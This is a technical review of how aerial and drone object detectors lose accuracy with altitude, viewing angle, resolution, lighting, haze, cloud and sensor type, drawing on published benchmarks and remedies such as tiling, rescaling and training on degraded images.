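If the camera with a 3 cm GSD at nadir is tilted to 30° towards a car standing side-on, the car's length in the image falls from 150 pixels to 75. Its roof, treated as a flat rectangle 1.8 m wide, shrinks from 60 pixels across to 15. Its side, which is 1.5 m high and invisible from above, takes up 22 pixels. More than half of the car's image shows doors, windows and wheels, none of which appear in nadir training images.

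Scale also varies within an oblique image. If the camera covers 40° from top to bottom and points 30° below horizontal, the viewing angle is 10° below horizontal at the top of the frame and 50° at the bottom. A car at the bottom is 4.4 times as long in pixels as the same car at the top. Altitude alone therefore does not determine object size in an oblique image, and researchers cannot work out the size from a log that omits camera pitch.

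Rotating the image in its own plane is much less of a problem. When a car seen from directly above turns a corner, or the drone turns on the spot, the same roof appears at a different angle. Rotation-equivariant networks, such as the aerial detector ReDet, handle this by design. They compute a feature map F that satisfies F(r(x)) = r(F(x)) for an image x and a rotation r, so rotating the image rotates the features in the same way. This is usually guaranteed only for a fixed set of angles, such as steps of 45°. Ordinary detectors can learn much of the same behaviour from rotated copies of their training images.

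No such rule covers out-of-plane change, the move from a nadir to an oblique view, which reveals some surfaces and hides others. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in tracking. Correcting for camera motion with a homography, a mapping that is exact for flat surfaces, improved all eight trackers tested overall but made all eight worse under out-of-plane rotation.

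### Measured losses with resolution and altitude

A test must hold the scene fixed to isolate the effect of resolution. Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018), in *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, made coarser copies of 30 cm satellite images, blurring each one to imitate the optics of a lower-resolution telescope. They trained YOLT, a YOLO variant for satellite images, and SSD, another one-stage detector, separately at each resolution. They counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.25 because they estimated that cars were only about 10 pixels across in the original images.

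| GSD | Pixels along a 4.7 m vehicle | mAP, YOLT | mAP, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 16 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 60 cm | 8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 1.2 m | 4 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 2.4 m | 2 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 4.8 m | 1 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The mAP covers five classes, including large aircraft that still span about 8 pixels at 4.8 m, so the scores at the bottom of the table are weak evidence of how well the detectors find cars. Performance rose significantly once objects exceeded about 20 pixels. Each detector was tested at the resolution it was trained on, so the table measures the effect of lost detail without any mismatch in resolution between training and use. A detector trained at 30 cm and used at 1.2 m would face both problems and probably score below 0.41.

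Incomplete labels can hide part of the drop in accuracy on small objects. An update to DOTA, an aerial dataset, added labels for objects under 10 pixels to the same images. According to Angelidis and colleagues, AP for small vehicles then fell to a median of 0.70 of its earlier value across eight methods, compared with 0.97 for the other 14 classes. The earlier scores were therefore higher partly because the labels left out the hardest vehicles.

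In real flights, the viewing angle changes along with the apparent size of objects. For *Archangel*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) flew a drone in 52 circles around people who stood, knelt or lay on the ground. Altitude ran from 15 to 50 m and the radius of the circle from 20 to 50 m, both in steps of 5 m. This grid makes it possible to separate the effects of distance and angle. For example, the camera is 54 m from the target both at an altitude of 20 m with a radius of 50 m and at an altitude of 50 m with a radius of 20 m, but the depression angle is 22° in the first case and 68° in the second.

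One study tested small YOLOv5 models trained on COCO, whose images were mostly taken from the ground. The smallest model worked fairly well at low altitude and failed at high altitude. All the models did worst on people lying down, probably because about 85% of the people in COCO are standing. A rescue team using these models to search from high altitude for an injured person lying down would encounter both weaknesses.

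Climbing a few metres can make small targets much harder to detect. In a landmine test in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), the mean detection score fell from 65.1% at 5 m to 25.4% at 20 m. At 10 m, the score was 72.3% for plastic anti-tank mines and 17.3% for plastic anti-personnel mines, which are generally much smaller. An altitude limit that suits one kind of target may therefore be far too high for another.

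Angelidis and colleagues collected 19 published comparisons that tested the same methods under an easier and a harder condition, such as low and high altitude, large and small objects, or short and long videos. The score fell under the harder condition in 315 of 318 evaluations. They did not select the studies at random, and the evaluations within a study are not independent. For instance, they found that detectors on UAVDT keep a median of 27% of their low-altitude AP at high altitude, but this figure is based on nine configurations from the paper by Wu and colleagues. The finding that harder conditions lower scores is well supported, but the 27% figure cannot be assumed to apply to another drone.

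In some datasets, detection is better at higher altitudes. On SeaDronesSee, a maritime dataset, the highest altitude band is the easiest, with a median score 1.41 times that of the lowest. Angelidis and colleagues point out that the bands also differ in viewing angle and in the mix of objects. In *WildBox* (2026), a dataset of African savanna animals filmed from drones, recall tended to be higher on higher flights (rank correlation +0.41). Recall rose more consistently with the animals' size in pixels (+0.69) and fell with herd density (−0.59). The flight logs also record zoom and camera pitch, which change an animal's size in pixels at a given altitude. Object size in pixels is therefore a better variable for setting limits than altitude, which affects detection mostly through size and angle.

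### Measured losses with viewing angle

After Hurricane Maria, the first public high-resolution, cloud-free satellite image of San Juan was taken at 51.9° off-nadir (away from straight down). Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019) cite this image in *SpaceNet MVOI* to explain why detectors for disaster relief need tests at steep angles. For their dataset, a satellite photographed the same 665 km² around Atlanta 27 times within five minutes, at 7.8° to 54° off-nadir, so season, weather and sun hardly changed between images. The labels mark 126,747 buildings.

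They scored models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), at an IoU threshold of 0.5. YOLT trained on all the angles reached 0.49 on images up to 25° off-nadir, 0.37 between 25° and 40°, and 0.20 beyond that. Mask R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, fell from 0.40 to 0.07. TernausNet, which outlines buildings instead of boxing them, scored highest, and they also trained it on each range of angles separately:

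| Test images | Trained on all angles | Trained up to 25° | Trained on 25–40° | Trained from 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 25–40° | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| From 40° | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The near-nadir model's F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.04 when it was applied to the most oblique views. Training on those views raised F1 only to 0.27. Most of the loss therefore remains even when the training data match the conditions of use, so adding oblique training images is unlikely to close the gap on its own.

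Resolution explains little of the drop in F1 for buildings at larger viewing angles. The images became coarser with angle, from 0.46 m to 1.67 m, so Weir and colleagues reduced every image to 1.67 m and trained TernausNet again. Its F1 fell only from 0.62 to 0.59 near nadir and stayed at 0.22 beyond 40°. This result applies to buildings, which were often a dozen metres across. A car at 1.67 m is under 3 pixels long, and the experiment of Shermeyer and Van Etten suggests that few cars would be detected at that resolution.

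An unknown part of the loss comes from how the buildings were labelled. The annotators drew each outline once, on the image closest to nadir, and the test used the same outline for every angle. But in a slanted image, a roof appears shifted away from the base of its building. If the line of sight at the building is 45° from vertical, the roof of a 10 m tall building shifts by 10 m. If that roof is 20 m wide, a perfect box around the visible roof would have an IoU of 0.33 with the label, which counts as an error. This penalty is fair for a relief agency that overlays detections on a map, because it needs the true positions, but too harsh for someone counting buildings.

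Viewing direction affects model performance, as does viewing angle. Models trained only on north-facing oblique images did particularly badly on south-facing views, which showed the shaded sides of buildings. Weir and colleagues suspect that lighting is the cause but note that these models also had less training data. Reporting results only by off-nadir angle would average the two directions and hide the difference.

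Newer, more general models still have this problem. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that accept any class name as text and need no training on the target images. LLMDet reached an F1 of 0.53 on the aerial dataset DIOR, which has relatively clean, object-centred images. F1 in the evaluation fell to 0.12 on the dense scenes of FAIR1M. Adding "Aerial view of" to the text did not close the gap. The paper attributes this to training on ground photographs, which teaches the models to recognise features such as car wheels and building fronts that are hidden from directly overhead. The datasets also differ in crowding and scale, so viewing angle is only one of the causes.

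### Testing an angle the model has not met

A random split of oblique and nadir images measures how well a model handles angles it already knows. *UAV-OVO*, a benchmark for recognising human actions in drone videos, has a better design that testers of detectors could copy. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-OVO*, estimated the viewing angle of each video and then built the test as follows:

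1. They trained the models on videos with depression angles up to 30°.
2. They left out videos between 30° and 40°, so that near-copies of the training views could not enter the test.
3. They tested on 3,100 unseen videos from the training range and 3,100 from above 40°, with the same number of videos of each action in both sets.

The third step rules out label shift as the cause of any drop. MViTv2-B, a video recognition model, scored 66.45% at the familiar angles and 33.94% at the steeper ones. Another model, X3D-M, scored slightly higher at the familiar angles, at 68.45%, but fell to 25.45% at the steeper ones. Choosing between the two based only on familiar views would therefore favor the model that performs worse at steep angles.

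To match the actions, Xia and colleagues added 981 videos to the steep set, nearly all from a different drone. These videos make up almost a third of the set, so some of the drop may come from the new camera and backgrounds.

A detector test can improve on this design by holding range constant. Since H = R sin θ, a drone that takes nadir images from 100 m should take images at a depression angle of 30° from 50 m. An object at the centre of the frame is then 100 m away in both, so distance cannot explain a loss of accuracy. Repeating the flight at several ranges with the angle fixed measures the effect of an object's size in the image.

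### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to fly lower or fit a longer lens. Halving the altitude doubles an object's length in pixels but also halves the width of ground in each frame, so the drone needs about twice as many passes to cover the same area. Software remedies are meant to avoid the extra passes.

**Rescaling by known altitude.** If a detector trained at a GSD of 10 cm, software can shrink a 3 cm image to 30% of its width so that cars have the size the detector expects. Enlarging a 30 cm image threefold also gives cars the right size, but it adds no detail. Ahmed and Pizarro (2025), in *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, calculate the image width needed in pixels from

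width = 2h tan(φ/2) × √(rec / obj)

where h is the altitude, φ the camera's field of view, obj the area of the smallest target in square metres and rec the number of pixels it must cover. The first part is the width of ground in the frame. For a person of 0.48 m² who must cover 80 pixels, the second part corresponds to a GSD of 7.7 cm. At 60 m, a camera with a 65° field of view covers 76 m of ground and needs 986 pixels, about a quarter of the width of a 4K frame.

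The method needs a reliable altitude. Ahmed and Pizarro had no reliable altitude for more than 3,000 of the images in their dataset and had to infer it from the apparent size of familiar boats. *Altitude-Adaptive UAV-to-Map Image Matching for Aerial Geo-Localization* (2026) estimates an altitude band from a single image, but uses it to match images to maps rather than to detect objects. The formula for scaling images by altitude also assumes a view from straight above. In an oblique image, one scaling factor cannot suit both the top and the bottom of the frame.

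**Tiling.** Software can cut a large image into overlapping tiles instead of shrinking it, run the detector on each tile and merge the boxes. Ye and Kyrkou cite gains in AP of up to 14.5% from SAHI, a widely used tiling tool. Tiling adds computing time, since a 3,840 × 2,160 frame cut into 640-pixel tiles with 20% overlap needs 32 detector passes. It can also make detection of large objects worse because tile edges cut through them.

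Ahmed and Pizarro combined tiling with rescaling, so that images from low altitude need fewer tiles. They tested a small YOLOv5 model on SeaDronesSee:

| Input | mAP | AP50, all classes | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image shrunk to 640 pixels | 0.16 | 0.35 | 7.00 |
| Full-size image in tiles | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Image rescaled by altitude, then tiled | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.87 |

Rescaling kept more than half of the gain from tiling and ran three times as fast. Ahmed and Pizarro emphasise small objects, for which their method had the highest AP50, at 0.47 against 0.42 for tiling alone. That comparison is less reliable because rescaling moved many medium-sized objects into the small class, so the two scores may not cover the same objects. Frames from the same flight may also have been in both the training and test sets, which would raise all the scores. In *Aerial Person Detection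 under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), holding out whole blocks of recordings cut recall from 32.7% to 12.3%.

The extra computation that tiling requires is hardest to handle on a search drone's small computer. Venkat and Anjali's best configuration of a small YOLO model at altitude needed as much computation per frame as 4 to 24 standard passes. They also tried having the drone send its 16 most promising crops to a second model on the ground, using 154 KB per frame. At new locations, this gave a recall of 53.7%, compared with 44.9% when they kept YOLO's own scores for the same crops. This method needs a radio link and helps only with objects that the drone's detector has already put in a crop.

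**Training on more sizes and angles.** Random resizing during training takes little extra compute and widens the range of sizes a detector can handle, but adding a narrow set of new images can improve detection at some distances and worsen it at others. Shen and colleagues trained their smallest YOLOv5 model further on a small set of real drone images of mannequins, most of which looked small in the frame. The model improved at long range but became considerably worse at close range. Adding computer-generated images of people, viewed from altitudes and radii of 5 to 80 m, avoided that loss. Together, the real and generated images raised AP50 by about 30 points over the original model.

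*Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation via Video Diffusion* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2025) uses a video model to generate new viewpoints from existing photographs and a tracking model to transfer the bounding boxes to them. This raised mAP by 2.8 points on VisDrone and by 5.9 points on a nadir dataset with 200 training images. Modest camera movements worked best, so the method adds angles near those already in the data but does not replace oblique flights when all the training images are nadir.

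A super-resolution model enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail. When Shermeyer and Van Etten enlarged 30 cm images to 15 cm, YOLT's mAP rose from 0.53 to 0.60, with an error of ±0.03 on each score. Enlarging 60 cm images to 15 cm raised it from 0.49 to 0.59. There was no gain at 1.2 m, and the changes at 2.4 m and 4.8 m were within the margin of error, so the method helps most where objects are already fairly clear. Some of the gain may come from spreading each car over more grid cells, since the study did not test images enlarged without added detail. The study dates from 2018, and newer models produce sharper images, but the detail they add may still be wrong.

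Rescaling, tiling and super-resolution address object size, but they can't supply viewing angles that are missing from the training data. Angelidis and colleagues found that giving the detector separate branches for different viewing angles raised AP50 on SeaDronesSee by 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 for branches based on altitude. Correcting a model's features during use helped less in the action-recognition test, where the method of Xia and colleagues reached 35.55% at the steep angles, 1.6 points above the uncorrected model. An operator who expects to work at steep angles still needs labelled images from those angles, and the results from Atlanta suggest that accuracy will be lower even then.

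## Light, season, haze and cloud

Altitude and viewing angle change an object's size and shape in the image. Light, season and weather mostly change the pixel values of the object, the ground around it, or both instead. A car photographed at night is still present in the noisy image, but thick cloud hides it completely. Testers therefore need to know how each condition alters the image before they choose a test or a remedy.

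### Darkness, shadow and season

A camera sensor counts photons, and the count varies at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day has a ratio of 100. At dusk, with 100 photons, the ratio is 10, and noise from the camera's electronics lowers it further. Raising the gain brightens the picture but amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

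A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image. A drone flying at 10 m/s with a GSD of 3 cm moves a third of a pixel in 1/1,000 of a second and 11 pixels in 1/30 of a second. A car 150 pixels long is still recognisable with 11 pixels of blur, but a person 17 pixels wide may not be. At night, street lamps light only patches of ground, and headlights outshine the vehicles that carry them. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), which adapts drone detectors to fog and darkness, notes that partly hidden objects become even harder to detect in low light.

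The sun's position determines the length and direction of shadows. An object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(e) on flat ground, where e is the sun's elevation. A car 1.5 m tall casts a 0.9 m shadow when the sun is at 60° and an 8.5 m shadow, nearly twice the car's length, when it is at 10°. Training images from midday mapping flights contain few shadows this long. A long shadow can reveal a standing person who covers only a few pixels from above, but it can also merge two parked cars into one dark area.

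Snow turns dark tarmac white, which makes a black car easier to see and a white one harder. It can also cover a parked car completely, leaving a smooth white mound. Trees hide parked cars in summer, but in winter the cars are partly visible through bare branches. A filter applied to a summer photograph does not reproduce these changes, so a winter test needs real winter images or a simulator that changes the scene.

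In *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, Mokayed (2023) released real drone images of vehicles in snowfall under overcast skies, on patchy snow in low light, and on fresh snow in bright sun. According to *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (2024), the dataset has 8,450 annotated frames with 26,313 cars, filmed from heights of 120 to 250 m. That is about three cars per frame, and successive video frames repeat the same cars, so a score for one kind of snow may depend on only a few vehicles.

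Simulation can supply matched images for every season. *Beyond Clear Skies* re-rendered 15 video sequences from three city models with green, yellow-brown and bare trees, keeping the camera and the target's flight path unchanged. It added rain, fog and snow at two strengths, for a total of 55,187 images. One setting combines heavy rain with light fog, because real rain also dulls colours and lowers contrast. The targets are drones, so detection scores from these images are only indirect evidence about overhead detectors. Testers could use the same method for views of the ground.

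The paper also finds that, in real datasets, images listed as rainy or snowy mostly show overcast skies or snow on the ground, with little visible rain or snowfall. Its own real recordings include sites filmed from the same camera position in summer and winter. A drone operator can get similar footage by repeating a flight path in both seasons.

### How haze removes contrast

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HazyDet*, a dataset of vehicles in hazy drone images, describe haze with the standard atmospheric scattering model:

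I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness of a point in clear air, and I is its brightness in the hazy image. A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance from the point to the camera, and β is a coefficient that rises with the density of the haze. The transmission t is the fraction of the point's light that reaches the camera.

For two neighbouring points at the same distance, the haze term A(1 − t) is the same and cancels out:

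I₁ − I₂ = t(J₁ − J₂)

Suppose a car has a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the road 0.3 and the haze 0.8. If half the light from the car and road gets through the haze (t = 0.5), the car appears at 0.70 and the road at 0.55, so the difference between them halves from 0.30 to 0.15. At t = 0.1, they appear at 0.78 and 0.75. That difference of 0.03 is about eight grey levels in an 8-bit image, which sensor noise can easily obscure.

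Weather reports make it possible to estimate t before a flight. Meteorologists define visibility V, strictly the meteorological optical range, as the distance at which t falls to 5%, so β is about 3/V. The path length is the slant range, H / sin θ.

| Altitude | Depression angle | Path | t at 1,000 m visibility | t at 300 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 90° | 100 m | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 100 m | 30° | 200 m | 0.55 | 0.14 |
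| 100 m | 15° | 386 m | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 250 m | 90° | 250 m | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 250 m | 30° | 500 m | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Tilting the camera from nadir to 30° reduces contrast as much as doubling the altitude. In an oblique image, the most distant objects are also the smallest, a correlation that Feng and colleagues confirmed in their data. The table assumes uniform fog. When the camera is above a shallow layer of fog, only the part of the path inside the layer reduces contrast.

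Software can reverse the equation to estimate the clear image, J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t, but dividing by t multiplies the noise. At t = 0.1, noise of 2 grey levels becomes noise of 20. Dehazing can therefore restore a scene's average contrast without recovering the details that noise has hidden.

Published values of β are hard to relate to visibility. Feng and colleagues drew β from a distribution centred on 0.045 and combined it with depth estimated by a neural network. If that depth were in metres, a car 100 m away would keep about 1% of its contrast and be practically invisible, so the values presumably apply to a rescaled depth. A test report should give t or visibility in metres as well as β.

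### Nineteen corruptions and transferred clouds

*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* tests how weather, blur, noise and image processing affect a wide range of aerial object detectors. Its benchmark, DOTA-C, applies 19 corruptions at five strengths to the 937 test images of DOTA, producing 95 altered copies of the test set. DOTA's 15 classes include ships, vehicles, harbours and sports grounds. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of everyday photographs, and fall into four groups. Four add random noise. Five add blur, such as that caused by poor focus, camera movement or zooming. The five weather corruptions are fog, snow, frost, spattered drops and extra brightness. The last five are digital effects such as JPEG compression, pixelation and altered contrast.

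The study trained 11 detectors on clean images only. Ten use a ResNet-50 backbone, and the eleventh, ReDet, uses a rotation-equivariant version of it. The table shows five of the 11. Every column after mPC gives the percentage of its clean AP50 that the detector kept.

| Detector | Clean AP50 | mPC | All 19 (rPC) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDet | 76.7 | 45.9 | 59.9 | 34.6 | 58.3 | 72.8 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
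| Oriented R-CNN | 75.7 | 40.7 | 53.7 | 30.5 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 65.5 | 80.1 |
| RoI Transformer | 76.1 | 39.9 | 52.5 | 28.6 | 50.2 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 78.9 |
| S²A-Net | 73.9 | 39.8 | 53.8 | 26.8 | 52.0 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 80.2 |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 68.4 | 37.3 | 54.6 | 30.4 | 53.6 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 80.6 |

RoI Transformer falls from an AP50 of 76.1% on clean images to a mean performance under corruption (mPC) of 39.9%. ReDet keeps 59.9% of its clean score, and the other ten detectors keep 52 to 55%. All 11 keep 62 to 73% under weather corruptions but only 27 to 35% under noise. One-stage and two-stage detectors lose similar shares of their clean scores, although two-stage detectors generally start higher.

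The weather average combines very different scores. RoI Transformer scored 63.5% under brightness, 49.2% in fog and 26.5% in snow. Its lowest score was 14.7%, under zoom blur, but part of that loss probably comes from image size. The study corrupted whole images before cutting them into tiles, and zoom blur moves each pixel in proportion to its distance from the centre. A point 1,500 pixels from the centre moves 150 pixels under a 10% zoom, far more than any point in a small photograph would.

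**Clouds.** The second benchmark, DOTA-Cloudy, adds clouds taken from real satellite images. The study cut 30 cloudy pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels from ten scenes by the satellite Landsat 8, and transferred the clouds in two steps:

1. Subtract a brightness threshold from the cloudy picture and set negative values to zero, which removes most of the ground. Then scale up what remains to restore the clouds' brightness.
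2. Blend the cloud layer into a clean DOTA image. If c is the cloud's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, each new pixel is roughly the ground times (1 − c), plus 0.95c.

The second step reuses the haze equation, with t = 1 − c varying by pixel. Detectors kept 79 to 86% of their clean AP50. RoI Transformer's detections hardly changed outside the clouds, but its confidence was lower for objects under cloud and false alarms increased. Detection degraded less for large objects such as planes than for small vehicles.

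These scores probably make cloud look less harmful than it is. A Landsat 8 pixel covers 30 m of ground, so a cloud 3 km wide is 100 pixels wide. In an aerial image with a GSD of 0.5 m, those 100 pixels cover only 50 m, with clear ground close by. A real 3 km cloud could cover the entire image. The method also adds no cloud shadows and does not grade the clouds by thickness. A satellite operator should report how recall changes with the share of ground under cloud and record fully covered areas as unobserved, since no detector can find a car there.

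DOTA-C's "brightness" corruption lightens images, and none of its other 18 corruptions darkens a scene to night levels, so the small loss under brightness is not evidence that a detector works at night. The AegisBench results, in which recall fell to zero in strong synthetic low light, are more relevant. DOTA-C's noise scores are also relevant to night flights, but real night images combine noise with darkness and motion blur, while DOTA-C applies its corruptions one at a time.

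The snow corruption adds flakes and streaks designed for ground-level photographs. It does not whiten fields or cover car roofs, which are the main changes snow makes to an aerial image. The fog corruption does not vary with distance, so it can't reproduce haze that thickens towards the far edge of an oblique image.

### Which architectures lose less

*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* attributes ReDet's lead to its rotation-equivariant features. ReDet scored 63.1% in fog and RoI Transformer scored 49.2%, but it is not obvious why handling rotation should help with fog. Training on randomly rotated images did not reproduce the benefit. It raised RoI Transformer's mPC from 39.9% to 41.2% and lowered Rotated RetinaNet's from 37.3% to 36.5%. ReDet is also a single model with a different backbone, so some other property of that backbone could explain its result.

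The study then replaced the backbone of RoI Transformer and left the rest of the detector unchanged:

| Backbone | Parameters (millions) | Clean AP50 | mPC | rPC (%) | Share kept under clouds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.1 | 39.9 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 75.1 | 39.5 | 52.6 | 79.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28 | 75.0 | 47.8 | 63.8 | 86.0 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 77.7 | 45.1 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
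| Swin-L | 197 | 77.7 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 85.9 |

ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, kept 63.8% of its clean score, the highest share of any backbone. It matched the mPC of Swin-L, a transformer with seven times as many parameters. Selecting a backbone by clean score alone would have ruled it out. Robustness increased with model size for Swin but not for ResNet.

Differences in pretraining may account for some of these gains. Swin-L was pretrained on more images than the other backbones, so its advantage over Swin-B does not come from size alone. The usual training recipe for ConvNeXt and Swin also distorts images more heavily than the older ResNet recipe, and this could make the networks more tolerant of corruption. The cause matters little to a buyer choosing among existing models, but a team designing a new one cannot yet tell whether to copy the architecture or the training.

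The results in *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection* (Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues, 2024) seem to contradict the Swin results. The researchers tested eight detectors on AOT-C, a benchmark for detecting aircraft with a camera mounted on another aircraft, and called transformer-based detectors extremely vulnerable. Their transformer model, DETR, kept at most half of its clean AP, while YOLOv5 kept more than 80%. This evidence is indirect because the camera does not look down at the ground.

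The two studies use "transformer" for different parts of a detector. Swin is a backbone, which extracts features from the image. DETR's transformer comes after the backbone and turns the features into boxes. RoI Transformer is named for transforming upright boxes into rotated ones, not for the transformer architecture. Faster R-CNN, which has no transformer, also did badly on AOT-C, falling from 52.9% to 29.7%. Results vary widely even among relatives of DETR, three of which, all trained for haze, scored between 25.8% and 36.9% on the real hazy images of HazyDet. Whether a detector has a transformer is therefore a poor reason to choose or reject it.

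### Real images by weather and light

Chen and colleagues' ATR-UMOD dataset lets researchers compare detection scores across real conditions. It pairs 13,353 colour images with infrared images of the same scenes, taken from altitudes of 80 to 300 m at camera angles from 0° to 75°. The labels cover seven kinds of weather, six levels of light, altitude, angle, time and type of place. The 1,503 test pairs come from different scenes than the training pairs.

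The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for two detectors that use both cameras. YOLOrs is an earlier model, and PCDF is Chen and colleagues' own.

| Condition | YOLOrs (%) | PCDF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Sunny | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| Snowy | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| Night | 35.4 | 41.3 |
| Foggy | 33.2 | 32.6 |

Both detectors perform worst in fog and at night, even with infrared. PCDF's score in fog is little more than half its score in sunshine. Chen and colleagues suggest that the single label "foggy" covers too wide a range of visibility, which may explain why their method does not help in fog.

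Both models score higher under cloud than in sunshine, and PCDF also scores higher in dim light (67.7%) than in normal light (60.6%). The lack of hard shadows could be the reason. But these comparisons are not controlled for altitude or location, and PCDF's mAP drops from 67.0% at altitudes up to 120 m to 50.3% above that. Altitude could explain the difference between cloud and sunshine if more of the sunny flights were high.

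As in UAVDT, "night" counts as a kind of weather, so foggy nights have no separate score. Chen and colleagues merged conditions that had too few images, and they report no separate score for rain. Someone planning to search in rain at night would have to collect images taken in those conditions.

### When infrared helps and when it fails

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works without visible light. *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) introduces DroneVehicle, a dataset of 28,439 pairs of colour and infrared drone images. About half the pairs are from daytime, 5,468 from lit streets at night, and 8,493 from "dark night" scenes such as car parks and roads without lamps.

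RoI Transformer, trained separately on each kind of image, reached 47.9% mAP on colour and 59.2% on infrared. AP for cars was 68.1% on colour and 88.9% on infrared. Darkness also affected the labels, as annotators marked 143,315 vehicles in the colour test images and 159,616 in the matching infrared images. If each detector's score uses labels from its own camera, the colour score leaves out many vehicles that were too dark to see, and the true advantage of infrared is larger than these scores show.

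Infrared is better than colour for detecting some objects and worse for others. On ATR-UMOD, YOLOv5s had similar overall scores on colour (50.7%) and infrared (52.5%) images, but infrared was much better for tank trucks (83.3% against 18.2%) and much worse for excavators (12.0% against 47.5%). Sun and colleagues found that other rectangular objects could be mistaken for vehicles in infrared images, because these contain no colour and little surface texture.

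An infrared camera needs a temperature difference to distinguish an object from its background. A parked car and the road under it warm and cool at different rates, so their temperatures usually cross after sunrise and again around sunset. During this thermal crossover, the car can fade from the image. Sun and colleagues also link crossover to "ghost shadows", vehicle-like marks where there is no vehicle. Some of these may be patches of tarmac that a parked car kept cool or warm before it left. A test of an infrared detector should therefore include flights at dawn and dusk as well as at noon and midnight.

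Rain cools and wets surfaces, which reduces the temperature differences that thermal cameras rely on, and water in the air absorbs and scatters infrared light. Thermal cameras can see through thin haze better than colour cameras, but dense fog blocks both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites reports from London Gatwick Airport, which closed for 36 hours after drone sightings. According to those reports, dense fog and light precipitation significantly reduced the performance of both visual and thermal cameras.

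**Misalignment.** Two cameras on a drone have slightly different positions and may not take their pictures at the same instant. At a ground sample distance of 3 cm, a car moving at 15 m/s shifts by 25 pixels in 50 milliseconds. Even a small shift can make a correct box from one camera count as an error against labels from the other. If a car measures 20 by 10 pixels and the second image is off by 5 pixels across the car's width, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.33. Chen and colleagues align their image pairs by timestamp and by a homography, which is exact only for flat ground.

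Combining colour and infrared images usually works better than using one alone. On DroneVehicle, joining the features of both images raised mAP from 59.2% for infrared alone to 62.5%. Sun and colleagues raised it to 64.0% by also giving less weight to uncertain labels during training and to colour detections in dark scenes. The last step, which merges boxes from three parts of the network, raised AP for buses from 80.7% to 87.1% but lowered it for cars from 89.8% to 87.5%. They suspect that non-maximum suppression removed some correct car boxes because the merged boxes overlap more.

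PCDF adjusts the weight of each camera to the conditions. During training, it works as follows:

1. The software writes the condition labels of each image pair as a short text, and CLIP, a model trained to match text with images, converts the text into numbers.
2. A filter drops labels that do not matter for that pair. The type of place, for instance, is often irrelevant at night.
3. The detector learns to estimate the same numbers from the images alone, so it needs no condition labels in use.
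4. From this estimate, it computes a score for each camera in every feature channel, a_colour and a_infrared, and turns them into weights that add up to 1.

w_infrared = exp(a_infrared) / (exp(a_colour) + exp(a_infrared))

If the scores are 0 for colour and 2 for infrared, infrared gets a weight of 0.88. PCDF reached 63.1% on ATR-UMOD, compared with 58.4% for simply joining the features and 60.5% for a version that set the weights without condition labels. Using the condition labels therefore accounts for 2.6 of the 4.7 points gained. PCDF beat YOLOrs by about 6 points at night but had no advantage in fog, where both cameras may produce poor images and changing their weights cannot restore the missing information.

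### Cleaning the image or retraining the detector

A team with only a colour camera can restore the image before detection or train the detector on degraded images. The HazyDet dataset can be used to compare the two approaches. It has 11,000 images with synthetic haze and 600 taken in real fog. The real-fog images are split into 400 for training and 200 for testing. The table shows mAP for Faster R-CNN.

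| Training and input | Synthetic haze (%) | Real haze (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images, no dehazing | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Trained on clear images, GridDehaze | 38.9 | 19.6 |
| Trained on clear images, DCP | 44.0 | 20.6 |
| Trained on clear images, RIDCP | 44.8 | 24.2 |
| Trained on synthetic, then real haze | 48.7 | 33.4 |

Training on haze helped far more than any of the nine dehazing methods tested. On real haze, three of the nine lowered the detection score, and the best, RIDCP, added 2.7 points. DCP added 4.5 points on synthetic haze but lost 0.9 on real haze. It relies on the same scattering equation that produced the synthetic images, which probably gives it an unfair advantage on them. Picture quality was also a poor guide to detection performance. C2PNet's output was closest to the clear original, but it gained less than RIDCP on both test sets.

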